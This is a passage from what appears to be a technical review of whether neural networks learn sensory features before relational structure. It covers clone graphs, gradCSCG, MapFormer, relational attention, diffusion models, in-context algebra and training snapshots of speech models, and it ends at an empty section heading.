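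Each clone belongs permanently to one symbol, so the model learns only the transitions between clones. It starts with random transition probabilities and uses them to estimate which clone was active at every step of a recorded walk. It then counts the estimated transitions, turns the counts into new probabilities, and repeats the process. Small initial differences grow because if one clone of the 3 is slightly more likely to lead to a 7, the model assigns it more of the visits on which a 7 came next, and this strengthens the link. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), which uses the method to map 105 locations with six tile colours, points out that once a later observation shows where the agent is, the model can also work out where it must have been earlier.

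George and colleagues tested the model in a room with 48 cells and only four colours. After a walk of 50,000 steps and 1,000 rounds of training, the most likely path used exactly 48 hidden states, one per cell. Learning was easier when the room had more distinct symbols. In rooms where only the cells near the walls differed, the model learned a 6 by 8 layout perfectly, but couldn't distinguish a few cells in the middle of a 9 by 11 layout. So even a learner that recognises every symbol perfectly can fail to learn the map if the symbols carry too little information about location.

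They also trained a single graph on five rooms that contained the same 25 symbols in different arrangements, without marking when the agent changed rooms. Halfway through training, many clones were still active in several rooms, whereas the fully trained graph used mostly separate clones for each room. The model thus learned a map that mixed the rooms before it learned to separate them. Because the symbols were fixed throughout, this sequence occurred within the learning of relational structure.

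In another test, the researchers fixed the transitions and made the model relearn which symbol each state produces. After training on one room, they put the agent in a second room with the same layout and different symbols, and let it walk 20 steps around the edge. The model then found the shortest way back, through cells the agent had never visited. It learned the whole room as soon as the agent had visited every cell once, faster than a model that started from scratch. A familiar layout helps, as "structure first" predicts, but the researchers supplied the right layout and froze it.

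Neither of these models has to learn sensory features. Given raw images, a clone graph would have to treat every drawing of a 3 as a new symbol, with nothing to link it to the others.

### gradCSCG and the digit room

Nikzad and colleagues built gradCSCG by adding an image encoder to the clone graph. The encoder turns each image into a vector *z* of 32 numbers. The model compares *z* with a short list of reference vectors, called the codebook, and gives the image the token of the nearest one. A decoder then rebuilds the image from that reference vector.

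Choosing the nearest vector is all or nothing, so a small change in *z* usually has no effect on the token, and the map's error can't tell the encoder which way to adjust. The map therefore uses soft assignments. If *e*(*k*) is the reference vector for token *k*, its weight is

ρ(*k*) ∝ exp(−‖*z* − *e*(*k*)‖²).

A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 gives both tokens equal weight, and a map that predicts a 7 can then move *z* slightly towards the 7.

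During joint training, the loss is

reconstruction + 0.25 × commitment + λ × map + 0.1 × diversity.

The reconstruction term is the error in rebuilding the image, and the commitment term is the squared distance between *z* and its reference vector. The map term is −(1/*T*) ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the clone graph assigns to a walk of *T* steps. The diversity term is ln *K* − *H*, where *K* is the number of tokens and *H* is the entropy of their average use, so it is zero when the model uses all tokens equally often.

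The researchers added the factor 1/*T* to prevent a collapse they had encountered. Without it, the map term grows with the length of the walk, while the reconstruction error does not. A model that guesses evenly among four tokens has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, at every step, which adds up to 355 over the 256 steps used in joint training. If the encoder gives every image the same token, the sequence becomes perfectly predictable and this loss falls to zero. Images then become hard to rebuild, but the extra reconstruction error is tiny compared with 355. The collapse resembles that of jointly trained video models, except that here the codebook shrinks to a single token.

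Dividing by *T* reduces the saving to 1.39, which is still more than the diversity penalty for using a single token (0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14). The timing of training therefore matters as well, and it has three phases:

1. The encoder, codebook and decoder learn to rebuild single images. The program then removes any tokens that the encoder never uses.
2. The encoder and the clone graph learn together for 2,000 to 5,000 updates. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of this phase.
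3. The encoder stays frozen while the clone graph learns from definite tokens for another 1,000 to 5,000 updates.

Raising λ slowly gives the codebook time to settle, and probably also gives the map time to become useful before its error strongly affects the encoder. Nikzad and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall scale of a loss, so a small λ limits the map's influence on the encoder without slowing the map itself much. They also set the map's learning rate to 100 times the encoder's. Once the map is good, collapse reduces the error less, because the map can predict four different tokens almost as well as a single one.

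The four test environments, including the digit room, copy those of George and colleagues. The model found every real border in all four, so recall was 1.00. Precision depended heavily on whether the researchers counted every transition above 1% or only those that the decoded (most likely) path used regularly.

| Environment | Cells | Tokens | Precision, all transitions above 1% | Precision, decoded path | F1, decoded path |
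|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 room | 16 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow corridors | 19 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 by 6 room, identical interior | 36 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A precision of 0.44 in the smallest room means the map contains the room's 24 real borders and about 31 false ones. The overlapping rooms have 152 real borders, so a precision of 0.16 implies about 800 false ones.

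That filter is lenient, because a real walk crosses only real borders. Nikzad and colleagues also checked the transition table directly. For each cell and move, the most likely destination was correct 97% to 100% of the time, so most of the false borders are low-probability alternatives to the correct destination. The map is good enough for choosing single steps, but a planner that treated every transition with a probability above 1% as possible would plan moves between cells that don't share a border.

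In the 6 by 6 room, all sixteen interior cells show the same digit. Nikzad and colleagues gave that digit 20 clones and each of the others four, which cut the number of hidden states from 201 to 57 without lowering recall. But this allocation also gave the model prior information about which digit was the most heavily aliased.

Recognition also worked well. The remaining uncertainty about a cell's token was 0.09 to 0.18 nats, roughly what would result if 2% to 4% of the images in each cell received the same wrong token. Nikzad and colleagues conclude that the map's error sharpens the codebook, but their evidence is that reconstructions stayed faithful during joint training, which rules out collapse and only weakly supports sharpening. They report no comparison with the tokens of an encoder frozen after the first phase, which they would need to show that the map improved recognition. Recognizing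 the digits may not require the map's help anyway, and the program has an option to train the encoder on digit labels during the first phase.

The loss curves for the overlapping rooms are consistent with the model learning features first. The reconstruction error stayed flat throughout the joint phase, while the map's error fell after λ rose, and fell sharply again after the encoder was frozen. Part of that last drop may come from the switch from soft assignments to definite tokens, because soft assignments add uncertainty. More importantly, the first phase trained the encoder before the map began to learn, so the curves could hardly have shown the opposite order.

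### A frozen encoder and three more stages

Zhang and colleagues trained their model on about 220,000 video clips of people handling everyday objects. The clips have no labelled moves and aren't built from a short list of symbols. A frozen image encoder turns each frame into features. One network, standing in for the hippocampus, turns these features into a code *p* for the scene's content. Another, standing in for the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, compresses *p* into a smaller code *g*.

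The model has to infer the "moves" for itself. An inverse model looks at the difference between two successive structural codes and summarises it as a latent transition, *z*. A forward model then uses *z* and *g* to predict the next structural code:

*g*′ = *g* ⊕ *f*(*z*, *g*).

The symbol ⊕ means that each number in *g* moves around a ring by the predicted amount, like the hand of a clock. The structure here is a pattern of change, such as rotation, not a map of which places are next to each other.

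Although the paper asks about simultaneous learning, the training has three stages:

1. On eight-frame clips, the model learns content and structural codes from which it can rebuild the frozen encoder's features. Penalties prevent collapse and encourage *g* to change smoothly over time.
2. On pairs of frames, the inverse and forward models learn to infer *z* and predict one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues keep to one step because prediction errors build up over longer sequences, and because the model might otherwise find shortcuts that bypass *z*.
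3. On eight-frame clips again, everything except the image encoder trains together. The model receives only the first structural code and the list of transitions, and has to predict the rest.

The model learns visual features first, then codes for content and structure, and then the rules of change. Stage 1 draws on more than single frames, because the networks see whole clips and the smoothness penalty favours codes that are easy to extrapolate. Each part has already had its own training when joint training starts in stage 3.

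The trained model separates content from change fairly well. Zhang and colleagues showed it new objects that rotated, moved or changed size, and trained a small classifier to name the transformation. The classifier was right 91% of the time using *z*, 89% using changes in *g* and 84% using changes in *p*. The model could also take the transitions from a video of a rotating yellow apple and use them to rotate a red one. When the researchers added the transitions for "right" and "down", the model drew a diagonal movement about as accurately as it did from a real diagonal transition. Rydel's linear models had to learn this kind of addition rule from facts about a grid.

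Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the structure came from the pretrained encoder. They removed the content and structural codes and inferred transitions directly from the frozen features, and the classifier still reached 85%. They conclude that their two-level design produces the abstraction, but most of the information about transformations was evidently available without it. The design mattered more for transfer. With it, a score for how much a generated object resembled the target rather than the source rose from 2.0 to 3.2 for single steps. They report these scores only for finished models, so it isn't clear what the joint stage added to the two stages before it.

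### MapFormer and the roles of tokens

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and the clone graphs receive moves and observations through separate channels. The transformer in *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) instead reads a single stream of tokens that alternate between moves and objects, with nothing in the input to mark which are which. It predicts the next token and is scored only where the agent returns to a place it has already visited.

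The model converts every token into a movement, possibly zero, on an internal map. It adds up these movements to get the current position, which it represents as a set of rotation angles. To predict an object, it searches for earlier tokens at the same position. To do this well, it must learn that "right" and "left" shift the position by opposite amounts and that "banana" doesn't shift it.

Single-layer MapFormers predicted revisited objects with 100% accuracy on two-dimensional grids, and with 99% to 100% accuracy on a harder task with larger grids, longer walks and fewer objects. A standard four-layer transformer scored 82% on the original task and 68% on the harder one. A MapFormer that could represent movement along only one dimension scored 66% on the original task, though it was perfect on a one-dimensional track. A version that ignored position and searched by content alone scored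 16%.

Rambaud and colleagues then examined the trained weights. Object tokens produced almost no movement, while tokens for opposite moves produced opposite movements. In the part of the network that passes on content, the pattern was reversed, with values near zero for the move tokens. The model had learned the tokens' roles from prediction alone, in a single stage of training.

A token's role is a feature of that token, but the model can't learn it from the token alone. "Up" counts as a move only because of its effect on the sequence, so the model has to learn at least some structure to learn the role. The map in turn depends on the roles. Suppose that each object wrongly shifted the position by a random tenth of a step. After 25 objects, the estimate would typically be off by half a step (0.1 × √25), enough to confuse neighbouring cells. After four objects, it would typically be off by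 only a fifth of a step. The model should therefore handle short loops while its estimates of the roles are still rough, and long loops later. It would then be learning features and structure together in the strong sense, with each improvement in the roles extending the map. This is still a prediction, because the analysis covers only the trained model and not snapshots from training.

MapFormer's designers also built in some of the structure. The model adds up movements, which guarantees that "right, then up" leads to the same place as "up, then right". The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine had to learn this. But order matters in family trees, because a brother's father and a father's brother are different people. For such cases, Rambaud and colleagues need a slower version of the model, which combines movements one after another. Every "banana" token is identical, so MapFormer also doesn't have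 to learn what a banana looks like.

### Imposed and spontaneous order

The collapse of gradCSCG is the best evidence here that a map depends on its features. When the map's error outweighed the other terms in the loss, the encoder produced a sequence that was easy to predict instead of useful symbols. Something other than the map had to keep the images distinct. gradCSCG uses reconstruction and a diversity penalty for this, while Zhang and colleagues use a frozen encoder.

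This doesn't show that features must come first. A reconstruction term can protect the symbols while the model learns its map, so a separate first phase may be convenient rather than necessary. Nikzad and colleagues introduced the warm-up, the rescaled loss, the gradual increase in λ and the diversity penalty together. They credit balancing the losses with preventing collapse, but don't report which of these measures are necessary. If the model still learned its maps without the warm-up, the case for a required order would be much weaker.

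There is even less evidence that the map improves the features. gradCSCG allows the map to correct the encoder, but there is little to correct when the digits are clean. A better test would use images that are hard to tell apart, such as 1s and 7s blended to varying degrees, and compare two copies of the model after the warm-up. The encoder would keep learning along with the map in one copy and stay frozen in the other. If the map helps, the first copy should assign more consistent tokens to the blended images in each cell, even when both copies have had the same number of updates.

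To find out whether the encoder or the map is learned first when training doesn't impose an order, researchers would have to start both from random weights, keep the loss weights constant, and score both at closely spaced snapshots. gradCSCG is well suited to this because it already has a score for the encoder (the consistency of a cell's tokens) and one for the map (its accuracy). Researchers would also need to vary the two learning rates, because a map that learns 100 times faster than the encoder might form first for that reason alone. If it still formed after the encoder, that would be strong evidence that it needed usable symbols first.

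## Controlled experiments on relations between objects or symbols

Nikzad and colleagues trained their encoder before their map, but other researchers choose the objects and relations themselves and train one network on everything at once. They can then test separately whether the network recognises the objects and whether it has learned how they are related. Most of these networks don't predict what happens next, so they aren't full world models, but their training doesn't determine the order in which they learn objects and relations.

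### Left and right in a row of pixels

Yamamoto and colleagues used 20 kinds of object, each filling one pixel in a row of ten. In training, each kind appeared alone in five images, and 15 kinds also appeared in pairs, with ten images for each of the 210 ordered pairs. Pairs made from the other five kinds test whether the network has learned "left of" as a relation that applies to any two objects.

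For each test image, the network had to pick the right caption out of 250: 20 for single objects, 210 for trained pairs and 20 for new pairs. A network that recognised both objects but ignored their order would be right about half the time.

A network with four transformer blocks and one with a single block both learned single objects first, then trained pairs, then new pairs. Only 100 of the 2,200 training images showed single objects, so the number of these images doesn't explain why single objects were learned first, although each image of a pair also showed two objects.

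The training loss jumped near the end of the first phase, but jumped little or not at all at the end of the second. The lack of a second jump is easier to explain than the first jump, because the loss covers only training images. A network that has memorised each trained pair can fit those images as well as one that has learned the general relation, so switching from memorisation to the general relation could leave the loss almost unchanged.

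The trained networks suggest what such a switch would involve. In a one-block network that generalised well, one attention head (a unit that selects which parts of the input to read) favoured the object on the right, whatever it was. In a network trained on pairs of only five kinds of object, the heads favoured particular objects instead of a side, and the network generalised poorly. Training on more kinds of object improved generalisation a lot, while training on more arrangements of the same objects made little difference. A network can therefore score well on trained pairs by learning many separate facts about particular objects.

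Yamamoto and colleagues also removed the part of the attention signal that depends on position. Accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%, but the network still chose captions that named the right two objects. Counting a caption as correct if it names both objects in either order therefore separates recognition from the relation more cleanly. They applied this count only to finished networks, but applying it to snapshots from training would show whether accuracy on new pairs pauses near 50% while the network recognises the objects and still guesses their order.

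### Drawing two objects in the right places

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, came closer to scoring features and relations separately. They trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The prompts used three shapes, two colours and eight relations. At regular points in training, a program checked whether the generated pictures had the right colours, the right shapes, the right colour on each shape, and the right relation between the two objects.

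The models learned the relation last. The order of learning was the same whether the prompt went through T5, a pretrained language model, or through a table that gave each word a fixed random vector. With T5, all four scores rose faster and closer together.

The relation score counts only objects with the right shapes and colours. A model that put two shapeless blobs in the right places would score zero, so this test could not have shown that models learn the relation before shapes and colours. The delay is still informative, because a model could have started placing objects correctly as soon as it could draw them, but partly trained models drew the right objects in the wrong places.

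A model can also get objects' features right but the relation between them wrong. When Wang, Fan and Pan removed information about word order from the random vectors, the model still got the shapes right 86% of the time and the colours 90%. But it put the right colours on the right shapes only 42% of the time and got the relation right 21% of the time. Guessing first which colour goes with which shape, and then which object goes where, would give roughly the same scores. More training would not have helped, because the input didn't contain the information needed to choose correctly.

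Too little variety in the training examples can have a similar effect. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that diffusion models generalised worse to new combinations as more combinations were left out of training, and that spatial relations were affected most.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on facts about finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each training sequence contains 200 facts written in letters, and the letters get new meanings in every sequence. A network therefore can't learn what a letter means once and reuse it, as it could with the color red in pictures.

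For example, the letters *a*, *b* and *c* can stand for the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock. In one sequence, *a* might stand for 1, *b* for 0 and *c* for 2, so "*ab* = *a*" means 1 + 0 = 1, and "*aa* = *c*" means 1 + 1 = 2. In the next sequence, *a* could stand for 0. The network has to predict each symbol from those before it, including the answer to "*ac* =".

The network can find that answer in several ways. If "*ac* = *b*" has already appeared, it can copy the answer. It can also copy the answer from "*ca* = *b*" if order doesn't matter in the group. If one letter in the question is the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, the answer is the other letter. The network can rule out other answers, because in a group *a* combined with different letters always gives different results. For example, "*ab* = *a*" and "*aa* = *c*" exclude *a* and *c*, leaving *b*. Or it can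 combine several facts using the associative law.

The table lists these skills in the order the network acquired them. The third column gives the share of training problems solvable with each skill but not with the skills above it. The last column gives accuracy on problems built to require that skill, with 50 facts in the sequence.

| Skill, in order of appearance | When it improved | Share of problems added | Final accuracy |
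|---|---|---|---|
| Placing "=" and "," | First sharp drop in the loss | – | – |
| Knowing which letters belong to the same group | Soon afterwards | – | – |
| Copying an earlier answer | Next sharp drop | 68% | 100% |
| Copying with the letters swapped | Just after plain copying | 12% | 98% |
| Recognising the identity | Gradually, after copying | 4% | 99% |
| Ruling out answers | Gradually, alongside the identity | 3% | 97% |
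| Chaining facts | Last | 4% | 60% |

The sequence recurred across random seeds and network sizes. The network learned one skill in two parts. It began to favour the two letters in the question as possible answers at about the time it learned which letters belong together. Favouring them was enough to get about 50% of identity problems right. It learned the second part, suppressing the identity letter, only after it had learned to copy.

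The order of learning mostly follows how much each skill improves prediction. The symbols "=" and "," make up two of every five symbols in a sequence and are always predictable, while chaining facts helps with few problems that the other skills can't solve. Saxe and colleagues' theory also predicts that models learn patterns with more support in the data first, so this order needs no explanation specific to relations.

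The network was almost perfect on groups of eight elements that were absent from training, even though no letter has any property that lasts from one sequence to the next. Learning relational structure therefore doesn't require features with a stable meaning. The network even needs relations to work out one property of a letter, whether it is the identity, which it can infer only from relations such as "*ba* = *a*". Todd and colleagues found that activity in the last layer clearly separated facts that included the identity from those that didn't, whichever letter stood for it.

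The network can do without stable meanings, but the experiment doesn't show that structure can come before recognition. Every *a* is the same token, so the network never has to learn to recognise one. The equivalent in the digit room would be to rearrange the room for every walk but print every 3 identically.

### Relations between features that nobody trained

Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, tested whether a network needs to learn features at all. Each of their problems shows five images of simple grey shapes. One property, such as size, changes by the same amount from image to image, while the others stay constant or vary at random. The network has to choose the sixth image from four candidates.

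For every problem, the network starts with new random weights and gets only ten training steps on the five images. Its encoder turns each image into a single number. Its relation module is also a single number, θ, which is the step that the network expects. If *z* and *z*′ are the encoder's outputs for two successive images, training reduces

(*z*′ − *z* − θ)².

The network then picks the candidate that gives the lowest value when placed sixth. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

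The encoder has three convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, and five upper layers, which combine those responses. Barak and Loewenstein froze different parts at their random starting values:

| Parts trained on each problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Encoder and relation module | 58% |
| Relation module only | 30% |
| Encoder only | 58% |
| Everything except the convolutional layers | 57% |
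| Everything except the encoder's upper layers | 34% |
| The encoder's upper layers only | 58% |
| A larger relation module reading frozen convolutional layers directly | 59% |

Training the convolutional layers made no significant difference. With random weights, some of their outputs happen to rise or fall along the sequence, and training the upper layers gives those outputs more influence. Training θ made no difference either, presumably because the encoder can rescale its output to match whatever step θ specifies.

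In the last version in the table, the features stay random and only the relation module learns. The larger module has nearly the same layers as the part of the encoder that it replaces, so it may itself be selecting the relevant property. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that a network can learn a relation without learning any features. A safer conclusion is that the network must learn which features matter, but doesn't have to learn the raw features it selects from. This may hold only for simple images. The small relation module also builds in the form of the rule, and when a property alternated between two values instead of changing steadily, the network did no better than chance.

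Learned features mattered more over longer training. Barak and Loewenstein trained networks on 1,000 problems that all depended on the same property, without resetting the weights. Accuracy on new problems of that kind rose from 58% to 74%. It rose only to 65% when the convolutional layers were frozen, but reached 80% when the relation module was frozen. Random features were good enough for a first attempt at the relation, but training them improved later attempts. This fits the idea that a network can start learning structure from rough features and improve the features afterwards, though the relation in these problems is very simple.

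A second study by Barak and Loewenstein (2024), *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies*, examined what happens when a relation changes after the network has learned it. They trained an encoder and θ together on pairs of images in which the shapes were larger on the right, with an added penalty to prevent collapse, and then reversed the rule. The network could adapt by changing the relation, so that it still measured size but predicted a decrease, or by changing the feature, so that it still predicted an increase but measured smallness.

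Both solutions work equally well, and the size of the difference between the shapes determined which one the network found. The relation usually changed when the shapes differed by a fifth of the maximum, and the feature usually changed when they differed by four-fifths. The switch came when the difference was about a third of the maximum.

A one-weight encoder shows why. Suppose the encoder multiplies size by a weight *w*, and the two shapes differ in size by α, so its outputs for them differ by *w*α in magnitude. The error changes *w* in proportion to α, and each change in *w* is multiplied by α again, so the difference between the outputs moves α² times as fast as θ. When α is large, the encoder adapts before the relation does. In joint training, the data can therefore determine whether an error about relations changes the relational part of the network or its features. If features change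 late in training, that does not establish that the network was slow to learn what things look like.

### Separate routes for features and relations

In an ordinary transformer, the same attention heads carry both kinds of information. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, gave each its own heads in a design they call the Dual Attention Transformer. Both kinds of head choose which other objects to read from. A sensory head then passes on a description of the chosen object *y*. A relational head passes on a list of comparisons between *y* and the object *x* that receives the message:

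*r*(*x*, *y*) = (*q*₁(*x*)·*k*₁(*y*), *q*₂(*x*)·*k*₂(*y*), …).

Each *q* and *k* is a learned map that extracts some aspect of an object, such as its colour, and their dot product measures how well the extracted aspects match. The head also sends a tag, such as *y*'s position, that identifies *y* without fully describing it. All the heads learn together from a single objective.

On a set of visual puzzles about whether objects match, the design needed fewer training examples than standard transformers, especially for the hardest puzzle, which required comparing relations with each other. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than a version with both kinds of head. Although the design separates what the heads pass on, each relational head still has to learn features of its own, because it can't compare colours until its maps extract colour.

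The mixture also helped on tasks that aren't purely relational. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.7% with fewer parameters. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tested similar language models trained on 10 million words. They did better than standard transformers on grammar tests, with some of the largest gains in subject–verb agreement. Using more of the attention heads for relations brought no further gain.

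Altabaa and Lafferty's learning curves plot accuracy against the number of training examples, with each network trained until it stopped improving. The curves show how much data a task needs, but not whether the sensory or the relational heads became useful first. Researchers could easily test this with the same design by disabling each kind of head in turn at successive training snapshots and seeing when that began to harm performance.

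### Why the order of layers is not the order of learning

The clearest sequence from features to relations appears across the layers of trained networks. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) took pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, and trained them further on two tasks. In the first, the network judges whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In the second, it judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so two pairs count as alike if the objects within each pair differ.

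In networks pretrained by CLIP, which matches images with captions, the early layers mostly moved information around within each object. At about the sixth layer, the attention heads switched to moving information between objects. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages. In the second task, attention within objects peaked first, then attention within pairs, then attention between pairs.

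Edits to the networks' activity supported this interpretation. Replacing one object's colour or shape information in the early layers changed the network's judgement, but this stopped working from layer 5 onwards. At layer 5, adding a direction representing "same" or "different" reliably reversed the network's judgement of a pair.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found a similarly sharp change in video encoders. They probed every layer of VideoMAE-v2 and of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the codes of hidden parts of a clip. Probes could read a moving ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, which Joseph and colleagues call the Physics Emergence Zone, probes began to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes.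 In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at this rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%.

This zone contains some heads that attend mainly to nearby patches and frames, and others with a longer range. When the researchers suppressed local attention there, a probe's fit to direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 (1 is perfect), while accuracy at classifying still photographs barely changed. The zone therefore helps the model represent motion. But it doesn't mark a border between features and relational structure, because speed and direction both describe changes between frames rather than properties of a single image.

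"Emergence" here refers to depth in the network. Joseph and colleagues examined fully trained encoders, so their results don't show whether direction became readable before speed, after it or at the same time during training. A trained network processes an input layer by layer, but training normally updates every layer at every step. A comparison in layer 6 has to use the output of the first five layers, but the network can learn it before those layers are fully trained. Barak and Loewenstein's networks, for example, learned to compare images using layers that were never trained.

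A network can process relations in its early layers but learn to draw them correctly only late in training, as Wang, Fan and Pan's image generators did. In the version with random word vectors, an attention head in layer 2 reads the relation from the prompt and marks where the first object should go. A head in layer 4 then reads which shape to draw there. Blocking the layer 2 head's access to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Yet the network learned to draw relations correctly last. Wang, Fan and Pan tracked scores during training, not individual heads, so the relation head may have formed some time before the model could make good use of it. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found a similar mismatch between layer order and learning order in a speech model.

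Pretraining is another complication for Lepori and colleagues' networks, because the perceptual layers may have learned most of their features from CLIP's training images and captions. The networks may also have learned to compare objects from those same images. Lepori and colleagues leave how the stages develop during training to future work.

Their failed networks provide more evidence about whether one kind of learning depends on the other. Networks trained from random weights showed no clear stages, and their accuracy was poor. The researchers then added one or both of two training objectives. The feature objective rewards layer 3 for storing shape and colour separately. The stage objective rewards attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. The table gives accuracy on new images after training in which each shape appeared with only a few colours.

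| Extra objective | Same or different objects | Same or different relations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Features only | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Stages only | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% |

Either objective was enough for the simpler task. A network with well-separated features learned to compare them, and a network trained to process each object before comparing it with others apparently learned usable features. On the harder task, either objective alone left the network at or near chance. With the stage objective alone, accuracy rose to 66% on the training images but stayed at 50% on new ones, so the network had memorised examples without learning the relation.

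This is evidence that weak features can block the learning of a complex relation, and that good features alone may not be enough. It doesn't show whether one must be learned before the other, because both objectives applied throughout training. Introducing the feature objective before the stage objective in one network, and after it in another, would show whether the order matters or whether the network only needs both by the end of training.

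## Training snapshots of speech and language models

In a controlled experiment, the order of learning may depend on the tasks the researchers chose. Speech and language models learn instead from natural recordings and text, and developers have saved snapshots of them during training. These models fill in hidden sounds or predict the next word, so they model language more than a physical environment. Their input features are speech sounds and words, and their relational structure is grammar.

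Speech models are a better test than text models of whether sensory features are learned before relational structure, because a text model receives its words as ready-made tokens. A speech model has to learn which differences between sounds matter, since no two recordings of "cat" are identical.

### Vowels, meanings and grammar in English speech

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden stretches of audio. They used one kind of probe for three kinds of knowledge. The probe is a matrix *B* that should make distances in the network's activity match distances from linguistics:

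‖(*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*))*B*‖² ≈ *d*(*i*, *j*),

where *h*(*i*) is the activity for item *i*. For two vowels, *d* counts the features of pronunciation that they don't share, such as the height of the tongue. For two nouns, it counts the steps between them in WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, as "cat" to "animal". For two words in a sentence, it counts the grammatical links between them. In "the dog that barked ran", the distance between "dog" and "ran" is 1, because "dog" is the subject of "ran".

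The score is the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the best scores for finished models.

| Knowledge | Speech model | Text model (Pythia-1.4B) | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | – | 0.2 for an untrained speech model |
| Noun meanings | 0.10 | 0.29 | Models trained on music, other sounds or French scored about as high as the speech model |
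| Grammatical links | 0.76 | 0.81 | The same models scored fairly high, mostly because of word order |

In the speech model's snapshots, the vowel score rose first, then the score for noun meanings, then the score for grammatical links. The curves overlapped somewhat, but Orhan and colleagues estimated that each stage took about ten times as much training data as the one before.

They also report that the vowel score emerged after about a billion words of speech, counting repetitions, or 90,000 training steps. Two more tenfold increases would bring that to 9 million steps, but according to de Heer Kloots and colleagues the model trained for only 400,000. So the tenfold gaps presumably separate earlier points on the curves, such as where each begins to climb.

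The middle stage is also doubtful because a network can get some WordNet distances roughly right from sound alone. "Dog" and "hunting dog", for example, are close together in WordNet and sound partly alike. This would explain why models that had never trained on English speech did about as well. Orhan and colleagues also rescaled each curve to run from its own lowest value to its highest, so a rise to 0.10 looks as complete as a rise to 0.76. They leave open whether word meaning comes before grammar.

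The comparison models did well on grammatical links because neighbouring words are often linked. Only the models trained on English speech matched the true links better than simply linking each word to the next. The early part of the grammar curve may therefore reflect word order, in which case the network learned grammar even later than the curve suggests. The case that this network learned vowels before grammar is thus fairly good.

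### Nine kinds of structure in Dutch speech

The Dutch study covers more models and more kinds of knowledge. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six networks on the same 831 hours of speech, two for each of three objectives:

- Wav2Vec2 has to pick the right representation of a hidden stretch of audio from among wrong ones.
- First-round HuBERT predicts labels that come from sorting short stretches of raw sound into clusters.
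- Second-round HuBERT predicts labels that come from clustering the sixth-layer activity of a trained first-round model.

The researchers measured a snapshot every 1,000 training steps up to step 100,000. One measure compares the network's activity with a standard description of the sound's frequencies. Others measure how well the activity separates speech sounds, syllable types, individual syllables, words and parts of speech. The remaining three test word meaning, the ability to tell homophones apart, and grammatical links. As a baseline, they used a Wav2Vec2 model trained on sounds other than speech.

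The timeline for one of the Dutch Wav2Vec2 models was roughly as follows:

| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | The match to the sound's frequencies rises sharply, then levels off |
| About 10,000 | Most scores for speech sounds, syllables and words overtake the baseline |
| About 25,000 | The score for parts of speech overtakes the baseline |
| About 50,000 | The score for grammatical links overtakes the baseline |
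| 100,000–200,000 | Only the score for grammatical links still improves consistently |

At step 20,000, the acoustic score was near its ceiling, while both grammar scores were no better than the baseline, a network that had never trained on speech. This nearly matches the pattern that "features first" predicts, but the acoustic measure describes the input almost directly, so a high score requires little learning. Speech sounds and words are better examples of learned features, and their scores were still rising at that point. Most of the curves, including those for grammar, began to rise at the start of training, so the order refers to when each score overtook the baseline or approached its maximum.

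The order was similar for both sets of starting weights and for first-round HuBERT. The middle group showed no steady progression from concrete to abstract. Scores for word meaning and homophones sometimes approached their maximum before the score for word form did. This is weak evidence that meaning came first, because people may pronounce homophones slightly differently, and the reference vectors for word meaning may contain information about word form.

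Second-round HuBERT learned more in parallel than first-round HuBERT. Both models have the same architecture, train on the same recordings and predict cluster labels, so the difference probably comes from the source of the labels. The second-round labels come from the first-round model's sixth layer, which represented speech sounds and syllables best. This probably explains why the scores for speech sounds and syllables peaked first in the second round. The order of learning thus depends partly on what a network has to predict, even when the data stay the same. The second-round model also had a head start, because an earlier network had already partly identified the units of speech.

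De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network learns grammar late. It may need to recognise words before it can learn how they combine, or it may be slow to use context from beyond a single word. To test which is right, they propose suppressing word-form information throughout training and checking whether this impairs grammar learning. If the network needed only longer context, it should learn grammar almost normally.

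### A turning point near step 1,000

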